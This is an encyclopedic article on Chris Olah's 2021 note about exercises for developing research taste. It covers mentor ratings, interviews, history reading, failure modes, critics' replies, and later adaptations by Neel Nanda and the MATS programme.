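# Chris Olah's "Research Taste Exercises"

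## The note and Olah's view of how researchers learn

*Research Taste Exercises* is a short guide to getting better at choosing research problems. Chris Olah, a machine learning researcher, posted it on his personal website on 9 January 2021. He uses "research taste" to mean, roughly, the ability to choose good problems. The phrase is older than the note. Dah Ming Chiu wrote about it in 2009, according to *Two rules for good research taste*, a blog essay whose writer learned the term from Olah.

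Olah calls the piece a rough note, a format he uses because polishing takes him a lot of time. He warns that he gave it less thought than his usual articles, that he may well not stand by it on reflection, and that he is not an expert. He thinks his own taste has improved and that exercises like these helped, and they seem to have helped the occasional person he mentored or managed. This evidence is an experienced supervisor's impression, without a comparison group.

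The note has three parts. The first gives five exercises. The second describes three failure modes, which are common ways a researcher's choice of problems goes wrong, and offers a possible antidote to each. The third collects replies to a companion Twitter thread, a couple of which flatly contradict the first exercise.

Olah works on interpretability, which he describes on his website as reverse engineering trained neural networks into algorithms that people can understand. He has no degree, having dropped out of university to support an acquaintance whom the Toronto police had wrongly accused of making bombs. In 2012 he took a Thiel Fellowship, which pays young people $100,000 to pursue their own projects. He later spent two years as an intern at Google Brain, which had about thirty people when he joined, before taking a job there. He co-founded Distill, a journal that aimed to explain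 machine learning clearly, and led interpretability research at OpenAI until December 2020, when he left with several colleagues to found Anthropic. The note dates from the few weeks around that move.

Most of what Olah has said in public about how researchers learn comes from *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, a long conversation that August on the 80,000 Hours podcast with its host, Rob Wiblin. 80,000 Hours is a non-profit that advises people on careers with social impact.

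### Too few verdicts

Olah starts by asking why taste is hard to improve. The only sure way to find out whether a research idea is good is to carry it out, which often takes months. A researcher therefore gets feedback on only a few ideas a year, or fifteen over a five-year doctorate at three projects a year. Even that feedback is hard to interpret, since a good idea can fail because it was carried out badly.

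His own career shows how slowly the lesson can come. He helped start Distill on the theory that researchers write few good explanations because academia doesn't reward them, and that a proper journal could supply the reward. After running it for some years, he told 80,000 Hours that he no longer believed two parts of this. He had come to think that explanations are scarce mainly because they are hard to write, and that the people who write them have a strong personal urge to do so that career incentives can't easily replace. He also thought Distill could sway few institutions, because the flexible ones would credit a good blog post anyway and the traditional ones found Distill too odd to count. No one could have told him this for certain at the start, though a sceptical friend might have guessed it.

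Most of the exercises collect what Olah calls proxy feedback, a quick judgement of an idea, such as a mentor's score, that stands in for carrying the idea out. He concedes that it is usually worse than feedback from trying the idea, but he wants "orders of magnitude more" of it to make up for that.

Olah needs the mentor to score many ideas because each score is less precise than the outcome of a finished project. If the errors in the scores are independent, the error of their average shrinks with the square root of their number. A hundred scores, each ten times less precise than the outcome of a finished project, then carry about as much information as one finished project, and ten such scores carry a tenth as much. Trading precision for quantity is therefore plausible with a mentor who can go through thirty ideas in an afternoon, but not with one who comments on two.

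But the sum only works for random error. If a mentor is consistently biased, say against unfashionable topics, further scores repeat the bias and the student absorbs it. Olah describes the feedback as noisy and doesn't distinguish random error from bias.

Before the exercises, Olah cautions researchers against forcing themselves to work on a problem that bores them because they have reasoned that it is important, since they will be much less effective at it. He hopes that the problems they judge most important will also come to excite them most.

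### Taste and technique

Wiblin hadn't had time to read the note before the interview, so he asked Olah to summarise it. Olah divided research skill into taste and technique, which he also called execution. He described taste as the ability to pick good problems and, slightly extending the note's definition, good ways to attack them. Technique is easier to see in a chemist handling pipettes than in machine learning, where it consists of training models, programming well, and small habits such as how one uses a code editor or a distributed computing system. He thought taste was probably the harder of the two to develop.

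In the interview, Olah said that the most useful exercise for taste is probably to write down a list of problems and have someone, ideally a mentor, rate each from one to ten. In the note, a student who disagrees with a score thinks it over and then discusses it with the mentor. Olah added in the interview that the student might even run the experiment. The scores then become a way to decide which few ideas are worth the effort of an experiment.

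For learning technique, Olah recommended pair programming, in which two people work on the same code. They pass on a lot of skill that is hard to convey in any other form. Wiblin suggested this is because apprentices in physical trades can watch a master's hands, whereas office workers seldom see a colleague's screen and can miss quite basic tricks for years. Olah agreed, and pointed to Jeff Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat, two of Google's most influential engineers, who program as a pair all the time. Research taste is harder to learn by watching, because people choose a problem only a few times a year and do so mostly in their heads, so a student who wants to learn how they do it has to ask.

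Both halves depend on other people, and Olah's career advice follows from that. When people ask him whether to do a PhD or join an industry lab, he tells them to compare particular research groups by how much they would learn from the people in them. He doesn't present his own lack of a degree as a model. He said that almost everyone who writes to ask him whether they should go to university should go, because few people work hard for long without outside pressure. Having already finished a large project on their own initiative is a good sign that someone might manage without that pressure.

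### Research as a market

Later in the interview, Olah offered another way to think about choosing problems, which is to see researchers as investors in ideas. An investment succeeds if the idea works and nobody else does it first. He finds this view powerful but doesn't claim it as new.

A researcher can work on what everyone already agrees is important. Many others are doing the same, so the gain is mostly that a result arrives a week or a month sooner. Olah thinks that is worth doing when the result matters, but he mostly tries to beat the market by working on things he believes the rest of the field undervalues. He gave two reasons why someone might be able to do this. They may care about something that others don't, such as safety or animal welfare, or they may have an insight that few people share. His own insight was that people can genuinely understand neural networks if they put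 in enough effort, which he called a big bet that most others weren't making.

Olah's remarks on skills suggest that an unusual combination of them can also be an advantage. In his early years he wasn't an exceptional illustrator or exceptionally knowledgeable about machine learning, but he may have been the best person in the world at the two combined. He also told a story, which he credited to Michael Nielsen, about the physicist Richard Feynman solving integrals that his colleagues couldn't. They had already tried the usual tools, so Feynman could succeed with different ones that were no better.

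This picture is in tension with the advice to learn taste from a mentor. An undervalued idea is one that most of the field rates too low, and a mentor usually belongs to the field. A student who keeps adjusting their judgement to match the mentor's scores will get good at predicting how the field rates ideas, which won't help them find the ones it underrates. The problem is milder when the student's advantage lies in unusual goals, because they can look for a mentor who shares them. It is worst when the advantage is an insight, because a mentor who lacks the insight can't take it into account when scoring ideas.

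Neither Olah nor Wiblin addressed this conflict, but the note's exercises offer some protection against it. In one, the student discusses disagreements with the mentor, which leaves room to keep disagreeing. In another, readers consider where their whole community's taste might be wrong.

Olah opened a 2023 talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, by recalling that a colleague of many years had once told him, matter-of-factly, that all interpretability research was obviously "bullshit". If that colleague had scored Olah's list of ideas, he would have given his work on interpretability a one. The remark stuck with Olah, but he stayed in the field, and he invited doubters in the audience to argue with him after the talk.

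### Olah's own training

Nielsen, a physicist and writer, was the nearest thing Olah had to a doctoral supervisor. He was writing a textbook on neural networks in Toronto and ran a seminar series as practice for it. Olah told 80,000 Hours that for six months to a year Nielsen treated him basically like one of his graduate students, which helped him "mature a ton as a researcher". The image-recognition results of 2012 had only just set off the rapid growth of deep learning, so a student who learned taste from Nielsen in 2013 wasn't learning the consensus. The conflict between mentors and markets therefore depends a good deal on which mentor one finds.

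The other episode was shorter and less pleasant. Before machine learning, Olah worked on 3D printing. He wanted to build free, open-source software for designing printable objects, and hoped that cheap printers in every home might one day end scarcity. He had met Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, through Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic but was then a graduate student giving part of his stipend to GiveWell. Over dinner in 2012 or 2013, Olah explained his plan to Karnofsky, who said he didn't think the project was valuable, but that it looked like a great way to develop skills.

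Olah was miffed, and it took perhaps a few years for him to be fully persuaded. He no longer remembers Karnofsky's exact argument. He now doubts that design software was ever what held 3D printing back. He also came to distrust the signs of progress that had encouraged him. Enthusiasts could print most of a new printer's parts, but not the hard ones.

This is a nearly ideal example of proxy feedback, because Karnofsky reached in one evening a conclusion that took Olah years to accept. It is weaker evidence that such feedback changes what people do. Olah says the dinner "contributed a little bit" to his leaving the project, but he was already excited about neural networks through Nielsen's seminar, and his main collaborator had dropped out. People also tend to retell harsh judgements with gratitude when they turned out to be right, as this one did. Olah has received at least two blunt verdicts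 on his choice of field. He now accepts Karnofsky's and rejects the one from the colleague who dismissed interpretability, but when he heard them he had no simple way to tell which was right.

Such frankness is also rare. Olah said that he struggles to give people negative feedback, has to push himself to do it when he manages them, and admires those who can call an idea nonsense. He thinks criticism should come with support, as Karnofsky's did. Wiblin had told a handful of people that their plans were terrible, got a mixed reception and grew more cautious. If many mentors are like these two, a student who asks for an opinion will hear a kinder one than the mentor holds. Asking for a numerical rating of each of thirty ideas may partly avoid this, because the mentor can hardly rate them all highly.

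### Since 2021

Olah seems to have written about taste at any length only once more, and he did not retract anything in the note. In March 2024 he and Adam Jermyn, a colleague at Anthropic, published *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, which offers rules of thumb for taste in work that relies more on observation than measurement. It deals with judging results, while the note dealt with choosing problems. Olah and Jermyn argue that interpretability is so young that researchers don't yet know which quantities are worth measuring, and that reducing rich data to a single number hides most of what is going on.

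They give an example from their own team, which had tried a change to dictionary learning, a method for splitting a network's activity into separate features. The summary statistics looked promising, but the researchers found they were misleading when they inspected the features themselves. They think the weak point of much careful-looking work is that even a precisely measured metric may not track the property people care about.

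The same doubt applies to a mentor's score out of ten, which is also a single number. The note uses the score only to find ideas worth discussing, so this doubt doesn't contradict it. But it is an argument against keeping the ratings and skipping the conversation.

Olah's own large bet, on interpretability, is still unresolved. In 2021 he thought he had found something very valuable in it, but said the jury was "still a little out". On 3 December 2026 Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year Anthropic's interpretability team had moved from its long-term effort to fully understand neural networks towards work likely to help with safety within about eighteen months. His reasons include the need to investigate misbehaviour in current models and the worry that a model's written reasoning will reveal less and less of its thinking. Neither reason shows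 that full understanding is impossible.

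## The exercises and the failure modes, step by step

Two of Olah's five exercises give researchers feedback on their own ideas, either through a mentor's ratings or through the results when other people carry some of the ideas out. Interviews, history books and self-examination don't provide this feedback, but they can give researchers a better basis for judging their next idea.

### Exercise 1: having a mentor rate ideas

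A respected mentor rates each idea on the list from 1 to 10. The researcher thinks over any ratings that seem wrong, then discusses with the mentor only the ones they still disagree with. Some low scores make sense after ten minutes' thought, so those don't need the mentor's time.

Olah doesn't say how long the list should be or how to fill it. Few people can produce thirty ideas on demand, so it helps to collect them as they come. Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on machine learning systems, describes how he does this in *My research idea logfile, 2016-2019* (2024). He keeps a single text file, adds an entry whenever he thinks of something that might become a paper, and skims the file when he needs a new project.

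Suppose a doctoral student in interpretability has five ideas. Olah asks only the mentor to score them. If the student also scores them, a step Olah doesn't include, disagreements are easier to find, as long as the student writes the scores down before seeing the mentor's.

| Constructed example: idea | Student | Mentor | Gap | Gap after adjusting for strictness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Repeat a known result about image networks on a newer network | 4 | 3 | −1 | +1 |
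| B. Build a tool for browsing what single neurons respond to | 6 | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| C. Find out why two networks trained on the same data make different mistakes | 7 | 5 | −2 | 0 |
| D. Devise a single score for how understandable a network is | 9 | 2 | −7 | −5 |
| E. Work out how a small language model keeps track of open brackets | 5 | 7 | +2 | +4 |

The student's average is 6.2 and the mentor's is 4.2, so the mentor marks two points more strictly. The last column removes that difference, and the disagreements over B and C disappear. E had looked no more contentious than B or C, but after the adjustment the mentor rates it substantially higher than the student does.

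D has the widest gap, and the student can only find out why by talking to the mentor, because a 2 could mean several things. The mentor may know that two groups have already tried the idea and failed, which would teach the student something useful about D but little else. The mentor may think nobody could tell whether such a score measured understanding at all, a complaint Olah and Jermyn make about many interpretability metrics. That reason would be more useful to the student, who could apply it to their other ideas. The two may also have pictured different projects, since a one-line description leaves a lot out. Or the student may have early results that the mentor hasn't seen, in which case the mentor's score should probably move toward the student's.

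E is also worth discussing, because the student may have marked it down for looking small and easy. In *Principles of Effective Research* (2004), Nielsen, Olah's early mentor, calls it a myth that a problem's difficulty is a good guide to its importance. He thinks that what the work makes possible and which new questions it raises often matter far more.

The whole exercise takes the mentor perhaps an hour or two. Its value depends on how good the scores are, and researchers have since measured how much experts agree when they rate ideas.

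### Objections to listening to mentors

Two of the replies Olah printed in the note reject the premise of this exercise. Christian Szegedy, who led the design of Google's Inception image-recognition network, wrote that most of his research errors came from listening to criticism from mentors he respected. He said most of his best work began as ideas that everybody called useless or uninteresting, or greeted with "good luck!" In his view, an idea has to be either ahead of the others or contrary to conventional wisdom, and the second takes less skill but more courage.

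Olah answered that there is a lot of truth in this, but warned readers about survivorship bias, the mistake of drawing lessons only from people who succeeded. He is right, and Szegedy's observation could mislead even if everyone reported their full record. Suppose a researcher tries a hundred ideas, and mentors dismissed eighty of them and liked the other twenty. Six of the dismissed ideas and four of the liked ones succeed. Most of the successes are then ideas that mentors dismissed, as Szegedy remembers. But one in five of the liked ideas succeeded, compared with about one in thirteen of the dismissed ones, so the mentors' opinions were useful.

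Szegedy's errors are also lopsided evidence. A researcher who drops an idea on a mentor's advice will notice if another group later makes it work, but will probably never find out if the idea would have wasted a year.

Olah also said that people differ in scientific maturity and taste, and that the same person differs over a career. He suspects that many PhD students would find it very hard to set their own research agenda from the start, while others would thrive. The AI researcher Jason Wei takes a similar view in *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, writing that people have to imitate at first but must later play to their own strengths if they want to beat the teacher. In *Practicing AI research*, he says that working closely with a very successful researcher helped him develop his taste, because such people aren't interested in incremental ideas. Szegedy had the opposite experience,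 though each account is only one successful person's recollection. Olah's answer is sensible, but it gives students no way to tell whether they would struggle or thrive.

Sergey Gorbunov, a cryptographer, goes further than Szegedy. His only advice on taste to students and junior researchers is not to listen to advisers, mentors or established researchers, because they have their own agendas and ways of thinking. He argues that graduate school is the only place where people can try and fail as often as they need to. He also cheerfully notes that his advice gives readers a reason to ignore it.

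Olah published no reply to Gorbunov. The point about agendas is fair, and Olah makes a similar one when he discusses students whose interests differ from their adviser's. The claim about failing freely is harder to accept, because a doctorate has room for few projects, and a student who fails at most of them may not get another research job. Nielsen's position seems more workable. He thinks researchers must end up with their own standards for what is important, but should first find out what their peers think, since people who work in isolation rarely contribute much.

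Studies of scientific careers suggest another response: consulting mentors who differ from each other. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* found that postdoctoral trainees in biomedical research were more likely to obtain an independent position if their doctoral and postdoctoral mentors had published dissimilar work and the trainees combined the two. Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, analysed more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and neighbouring parts of physics and chemistry. Students with several supervisors later supervised more students themselves. Those whose supervisors came from different specialities were more likely to supervise many students, but also more likely to supervise none.

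These studies measured careers rather than choice of problems, and students who attract two supervisors may be stronger to begin with. Still, a second opinion takes little effort to get, because it only adds another column of scores. If a mentor from a neighbouring field also gives D a 2, the low score is unlikely to reflect only one person's agenda. If that mentor gives it an 8, the student has found a difference between two research communities that is worth understanding.

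### Exercise 2: watching others try one's ideas

Olah thinks that researchers who put effort into brainstorming have tens or hundreds of ideas for each one they try, and that other people will eventually carry out some of the rest. He admits that it can be uncomfortable for researchers to see someone else publish an idea they had, but he says it gives them precious feedback without having to do the project themselves. He tells them to compare the results with what they expected.

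This feedback has an advantage over a mentor's score because it comes from work somebody has done. Getting it takes little effort beyond keeping up with the literature. But it may come years late, and it concerns another group's version of the idea, which they may have carried out badly for reasons an outsider can't see.

Researchers can also misremember a result as one they expected. A dated file like Carlini's can prove that the idea came first, but a fair comparison between prediction and result also requires writing down beforehand what they think the experiment will show.

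Failures are also harder to see than successes. Suppose other groups try forty of a researcher's ideas and ten work. All ten appear as papers, but only three of the thirty failures do. The researcher sees thirteen outcomes, ten of them good, and concludes that their ideas work about three times in four, when the true figure is one in four. They can partly correct this by asking around about unpublished attempts.

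A paper's reception is a poor substitute for its results. After winning a prize at Eurocrypt, a cryptography conference, Carlini wrote in *How to win a best paper award* (2026) that whether any particular paper wins an award is mostly luck, though he doesn't think luck is the only factor.

This exercise is the closest Olah comes to having researchers practise predicting experimental results, because the comparison requires an initial expectation. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, has since recommended practising prediction directly. A reply from the machine learning researcher Preetum Nakkiran also involves some prediction. He suggests that before committing more than a month to a project, a researcher should write a few pages on why the question is interesting, why the answer will be valuable and what they expect to find, and then get feedback.

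### Exercise 3: asking researchers how they choose

In this exercise, the researcher interviews people around them about why they work on the problems they do, how they pick them and what their big picture of research is. If an interview is great, Olah suggests writing it up, with the person's permission. PhD students often get short meetings with visitors to their lab and use them to pitch their own project, which may not be very productive if the visitor's interests lie elsewhere. Olah suspects the students would get more out of talking about how to do research. Nakkiran agreed, and added that people almost never put their big-picture goals in their papers.

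However, good researchers can't always say how they choose what to work on. People often ask Carlini how he does it, and the only part of his method he considers a process is his file of ideas. He picks from it whatever seems most interesting, exciting or important, or whatever he is looking for at the moment, which doesn't give a student much to use.

It may work better to ask about particular decisions, such as which project the person nearly did instead. Nielsen thinks researchers should constantly ask themselves which promising ideas in their field failed and why, and an interviewer could ask the same question. Even then, the person may make the decision sound neater than it was. Olah observes that researchers often start on a problem more through circumstance than deliberate choice.

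An interview takes half an hour for someone inside a lab, but an outsider needs to do more work to get one. Olah told 80,000 Hours that 99% of the unsolicited emails he gets are terrible, and that even a nicely written request for a half-hour call about getting into machine learning is unlikely to succeed. He spent a week on some of the emails that mattered most to him. Many of his most effective emails were only a few paragraphs long, but he had read five of the person's papers before writing them. He also advises writing to people who are a little less famous.

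### Exercise 4: reading the history of science

The researcher reads history and asks why some people focused on important directions that their contemporaries ignored. Olah recommends Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, which argues that scientists normally work within a shared framework and only occasionally replace it. The researcher can look up how each past decision turned out instead of waiting for a result.

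Knowing the outcome can also mislead, because it makes the doubters look foolish. *Studying early stage science*, an introduction to a research programme on how young sciences develop, describes Galileo's visit to Bologna in 1610 to demonstrate his telescope. The learned men there were sceptical for understandable reasons. People didn't yet understand the optics well, some of Galileo's claims contradicted established wisdom, and the instrument was hard to use and magnified no more than twenty times. A reader who wants to learn about taste has to ask what a careful person there should have believed at the time.

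Nielsen gives the example of the scanning tunnelling microscope, which can image individual atoms. He writes that the basic idea had been around for years, but nobody had seriously tried to build one until its inventors did so with very little money. This reflects worse on the physicists who passed over the microscope than the Galileo example does on his audience, because the physicists only had to notice that a promising device was missing, not weigh doubtful evidence.

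Histories also over-represent neglected ideas that turned out to be right. Someone who reads only about those could easily conclude that neglect is a good sign, so it is worth looking for directions that people were right to ignore.

### Exercise 5: questioning one's own community

Olah thinks a researcher's collaborators and adviser probably have a strong influence on their taste. The blog post *Early lessons about independent exploration* (2024) defines a research field as a community that shares some methods and a small set of problems its members agree are important. If that is right, newcomers absorb a field's taste by joining it. Nielsen writes that staying is comfortable because a fashionable subfield comes with a standard story about why it matters, accepted models of a good problem, and an audience ready to appreciate the work.

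Olah therefore asks researchers where their own taste and their community's have been wrong over the last few years, and where the community might be wrong now, even if they aren't sure. He also asks them to find a neighbouring school with significantly different taste, state the strongest version of its view, and explain why they agree or disagree. Finally, he asks what they want from research, such as understanding, fun or a better world, and whether the problems they're working on serve that goal.

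Olah and Jermyn's later essay contains a good example of engaging with a rival school, although they didn't write it as an exercise. Before arguing against single-number measurements in interpretability, they explain why mature sciences can rely on them. An experiment on gravitational waves might test general relativity against one named alternative, and then one well-chosen number can be enough to decide between them. They object that interpretability has no such short list of hypotheses. They compare the field to a physicist in the 1800s trying to explain how the Sun produces energy, who would have missed nuclear physics entirely.

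The exercise requires only time, but the researcher judges their own work and can easily write a "strongest version" that no member of the other school would recognise. A simple check would be to show it to one of them.

### Three ways that taste goes wrong

The first failure mode on Olah's list is excessive attachment to one research direction. Many researchers start on a problem, often by accident, and then find it hard to move on. He suggests that every one or two years they set aside a week or two to read new work, talk to people, list the other directions that look most promising, and ask which one they would choose if they were starting from scratch. This takes between 1% and 4% of a researcher's time, which seems like a small share.

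A researcher who answers the question as if starting from scratch rightly disregards the years already spent, but also disregards the skills gained in those years, which still count. It might be better to ask what they would start today with the skills they now have.

The second failure is trying to choose a perfect problem, or waiting for a brilliant insight, before doing any work in the area. Olah says taste needs both theoretical knowledge and "research intimacy", the close familiarity with a subject that comes from hands-on work. He recommends helping with someone else's project, which teaches a lot without a long commitment and should be less stressful than leading one. The alternative is to do short projects of one's own.

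Nielsen compares a beginner who attempts only the hardest problems to a novice pole vaulter who insists on setting the bar at five metres. The vaulter never tries a more realistic height, where failing could be instructive. Nielsen has seen people burn out this way. Lack of intimacy with the subject also weakens the rating exercise, because a student who has never trained a network may not understand why the mentor gave an idea a 2.

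The third failure comes from an environment that doesn't fit the researcher's interests. Olah sometimes talks to PhD students who are twisting their interests into something palatable to their adviser. He thinks this produces ideas "optimized for compromise rather than quality" and deprives the students of a chance to build taste. It can happen even in a group that nominally lets people work on anything, since it is hard to pursue a direction that no one nearby is enthusiastic about. In such a group, a mentor's scores may mostly reflect how well each idea suits the mentor.

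Olah says the student can either move to a group that shares their interests or temporarily adopt their current group's interests and try to choose well within them. He generally favours moving, once the student has thought hard about what they want and found something that actively excites them.

Adopting the group's interests is in some tension with his advice against forcing yourself to work on something that doesn't excite you. It makes most sense for a student who has no strong preference yet, or who can become curious about the group's problems after some time with them. Nielsen is wary of relying on enjoyment alone. He once heard the physicist Max Dresden tell young people to work on what they found fun and interesting instead of aiming for a Nobel Prize. Nielsen thought this was partly right, but would have preferred to tell them to aim for work of the highest quality by their own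 standards of what is important.

### Suggestions from readers

Olah notes that many of the other suggestions he received exercise good taste more than they build it. Rachel Prudden, for example, suggests that researchers imagine another group has published the paper they have in mind, and ask whether they would be excited to read it. Olah thinks this is a pretty good heuristic. It removes pride of ownership and the prospect of credit, so the researcher considers only whether the result is interesting. But the answer still comes from the taste the researcher already has. It also doesn't settle whether they are the right person to do the work, since people enjoy reading many papers they would be badly placed to write.

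The mathematician Richard Hamming was known for asking colleagues what the important problems in their field were, and why they weren't working on them. Andy Matuschak, a designer and researcher who works on tools for thinking, proposed an "anti-Hamming question", which is the same question about the most interesting problems. Olah called it a great question. It could help a researcher who chose a problem out of duty and is bored by it.

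Matuschak also described his own failure mode of rushing to carry out an idea as soon as it looks feasible. If he thinks about it for longer, he can often develop a deeper version to work on instead.

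## Use by alignment researchers and mentorship programmes

A few researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, have shared Olah's note with students and readers. Most of the evidence is links and reading lists, which show that people thought the note worth recommending, but not whether anyone did the exercises.

### Where the note turns up

Alex Turner assigned the note to an AI alignment reading group at Oregon State University, together with an essay by Nielsen. Turner's email asked how graduate students could learn to "intuit which directions are promising and important", and presented the session as a break from the group's usual subject. The mailing list's archive dates the email 7 April but gives no year. The note came out in January 2021, so the email was sent in April 2021 at the earliest, and probably that year.

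80,000 Hours mentioned the note in the text accompanying its 2021 interview with Olah. Its April 2025 compilation of career advice from sixteen former guests, *Serendipity, weird bets, & cold emails that actually work*, replayed about five minutes of Olah discussing taste and technique.

Neel Nanda has the closest connection to Olah. He writes in *About Me* that he worked on interpretability under Olah at Anthropic, and he now runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team. Nanda's *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025) links to the note without naming Olah, apparently where it advises beginners to learn by making predictions and seeing which come true. Later that year, Nanda published exercises for newcomers to interpretability under the heading "Research Taste Exercises" and credited Olah as the inspiration. This is the clearest case of someone building on Olah's exercises as well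 as recommending them.

The note also appears in *Meta-Research*, one researcher's undated list of resources on how to do research, next to Nielsen's *Principles of Effective Research*. In April 2026 a recent graduate who studies information retrieval cited the note in an essay on developing taste. The graduate had held nearly a hundred one-on-one conversations, at first to decide whether to do a PhD. The conversations sound a lot like Olah's interview exercise, but the graduate doesn't say the note prompted them.

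Much other writing shares the note's ideas but shows no sign of drawing on it. LessWrong, an online forum where alignment researchers publish, has a *Research Taste* topic page that includes a 2023 post in which Lawrence Chan urges machine learning researchers to "touch reality as soon as possible". Olah also tells people to start hands-on work early, but experienced researchers can easily reach that conclusion on their own.

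### Nanda's wider definition

Olah uses "research taste" mainly to mean the ability to choose good problems. Nanda considers this only one facet, and uses the term for good judgement in any open-ended decision during a project.

Suppose a researcher starts with one of his examples, the vague question of what changes inside a language model when developers train it to chat. The first experiments turn up several oddities, and taste helps the researcher see which deserve a closer look. One might suggest that the model stores a summary of the user's message at the marker that ends it. The researcher then needs taste to design an experiment whose result would depend on whether this is true. They need it again when writing up, to pick the few claims that are interesting and defensible.

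With this definition, researchers get feedback more often. A researcher learns whether a problem was worth choosing only a few times a year, but chooses experiments all the time and often finds out within days whether they were informative. Nanda thinks good judgement is a fairly general skill, so getting better at one kind of decision often helps with the others.

Nanda's only evidence that small decisions teach researchers about large ones is his experience supervising more than twenty papers. If small decisions teach little about large ones, a student could become excellent at designing experiments and still spend years on problems that don't matter. Nanda himself tells researchers to expect their sense for projects to develop more slowly than their sense for experiments. He also thinks taste often carries over poorly from one field to another, which suggests that it depends heavily on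 specific knowledge.

Nanda compares learning taste to training a neural network, which starts out poor and improves as it sees examples. A mentor's answers are like labelled examples, because they directly give what the mentor thinks is right. Doing one's own research is more like reinforcement learning, in which a system slowly learns by trial and error. The learner can develop taste faster by finding more examples or by learning more from each one. Olah's exercises mostly provide more examples, while Nanda puts equal effort into both.

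### Predicting the mentor's answer

Before a meeting, Nanda has the student write down their questions and the answers they expect from the mentor. The student then asks the questions and looks into any answers they didn't expect. To check that they have followed the mentor's reasoning, they repeat it in their own words and ask what they have missed. Nanda says this is one of his most effective ways of learning from people.

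He also adds a step to the rating exercise. The student spends at least an hour writing down twenty or more ideas, then privately rates each one out of ten before looking at the mentor's ratings. Committing to a number first keeps students from persuading themselves later that they agreed with the mentor all along.

Students can privately record both their own rating of an idea and the rating they expect their mentor to give. Nanda uses these in separate exercises, but they work well together. In the constructed example above, the student gave a 9 to the idea of a single score for how understandable a network is, and the mentor gave it a 2. If the student had predicted a 3, they probably already knew the mentor's objection, and the two can go straight to arguing about whether it is right. If the student had predicted an 8, either the mentor saw a problem the student missed or the mentor misunderstood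 the idea. Recording both numbers also lets students get better at predicting their mentor without giving up their own opinion, which they will need if they want to find ideas that the field undervalues.

Predicting the mentor's answers takes almost no extra time from the mentor, who would have answered the questions anyway. A student who asked five questions at each weekly meeting would have fifty predictions to check after ten weeks. But most would be about the next experiment or an odd result, so they would teach the student less about choosing problems than a list of thirty ideas would.

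Neither more predictions nor more ratings correct a mentor's bias. Nanda warns that many mentors aren't great researchers and may have bad taste. Even a good mentor's taste can go out of date. Nanda now advises newcomers against studying small networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks, as he once did, and he counts some papers he co-wrote as part of a recent fad. According to MATS's page *Neel Nanda*, he has also become more pessimistic since mid-2024 about the most ambitious kind of interpretability, which Olah bet on. A student who had learned by 2023 to predict Nanda perfectly would have picked up preferences he has since dropped. The paraphrasing is therefore worth taking seriously, because a student who knows why a mentor likes a direction can notice when the reasons stop applying.

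Students without a mentor can practise on published papers. Nanda suggests reading the introduction, stopping to predict the methods and main results, and then reading on. Papers are plentiful, and students can check their predictions within the hour. But the authors have already chosen the problem, and journals and conferences favour positive results, so the exercise mostly trains a sense for experiments.

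Nanda also wants researchers to review their finished projects, including the failures, and ask whether each outcome came from luck, execution or judgement. He recommends spending at least an hour on this, even after a project of a few days. The review partly addresses a difficulty Olah raises, that a good idea can fail because of poor execution. Researchers are still judging their own work, however, and may prefer to blame luck. Writing down beforehand why an idea seems good, as Nanda advises, makes it harder to blame luck wrongly.

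### Whether beginners should work on taste

Despite these methods, Nanda tells beginners to mostly ignore taste at first. He sorts research skills by how long learners wait for feedback, and advises starting with the skills that have the quickest feedback.

| Time to feedback | Skills |
|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Writing and debugging code for experiments; interpreting a single result |
| Days | Understanding the field's main concepts; exploring without getting stuck; writing up results |
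| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment; knowing when to change direction; spotting bad ideas without trying them |
| Months | Coming up with good ideas |

In Nanda's plan, a newcomer to interpretability spends at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. They can get a problem from a mentor or extend a published paper, so they don't need research taste yet. After that they work in sprints of one or two weeks, and change direction at the end of each unless the project looks truly promising. They start to practise choosing problems only at this stage.

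A student can finish between four and twenty throwaway projects in four weeks, while a doctoral student might finish fifteen projects in five years. This comparison makes the short projects look more useful than they are, because three days' work rarely shows whether a large problem was worth choosing. They do give the student a lot of practice at the other parts of research.

Olah partly agrees, since he thinks taste needs "research intimacy". But he offers hands-on work as a remedy for one failure mode, and *Research Taste Exercises* doesn't tell beginners to put off the other exercises until they have hands-on experience.

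Nanda's order makes sense for interpretability, the field he had in mind, where experiments are often quick. He hopes his guide is also useful in other experimental sciences with short feedback loops. In a field where one experiment takes a year, a beginner can't do ten throwaway projects, so a mentor's opinion of thirty ideas is much more useful. Even in interpretability, a beginner with a willing mentor loses little by trying the rating exercise early, because it is short.

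Nanda also worries about overconfidence. In his experience, new researchers become confident in their ideas well before they can recognise bad ones. He doesn't mind if someone pursues an idea they love once or twice and sees it fail, particularly while projects are short. A mentor's low score might have saved them the time, but a failed experiment is harder to dispute. Olah took years to accept Karnofsky's verdict on his 3D printing project.

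### Taste at MATS

Turner and Nanda have taught at MATS, a mentorship programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced ones for several months. In their review of its Winter 2023–24 programme, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues name taste as one of the three qualities that MATS selects for and develops. The other two are depth (technical command of a specialist area) and breadth (familiarity with the wider field).

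MATS defines taste as good judgement about research direction and strategy, including which questions to investigate, which assumptions to test, how to measure progress and when to abandon a line of work. This definition is therefore closer to Nanda's than to Olah's. MATS also includes weighing a project's risks, such as the chance that safety research will help make AI systems more powerful.

That winter MATS accepted 63 scholars, about 15% of those who applied. The main phase lasted ten weeks, and mentors spent a median of two hours a week communicating with each scholar. Scholars could also attend a workshop on making research ideas concrete. Halfway through, each had to write a plan explaining which risk from AI their project addressed and how it would help, and former scholars graded the plans. These plans resemble the project proposals Nakkiran suggested to Olah, though many research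 programmes ask for something similar.

Nanda ran his own training beforehand for thirty people, ten of whom went on to the main phase. They watched him do research live and brainstorm open problems, and did a lot of pair programming. The live sessions let students see some of the choices researchers usually make in their heads.

MATS scholars rated their own taste, depth and breadth out of ten at the start and end of the programme. Their average rating rose by 1.35 points for taste, 1.53 for depth and 1.93 for breadth. These figures are nearly three years old and provide little evidence about whether MATS improves taste.

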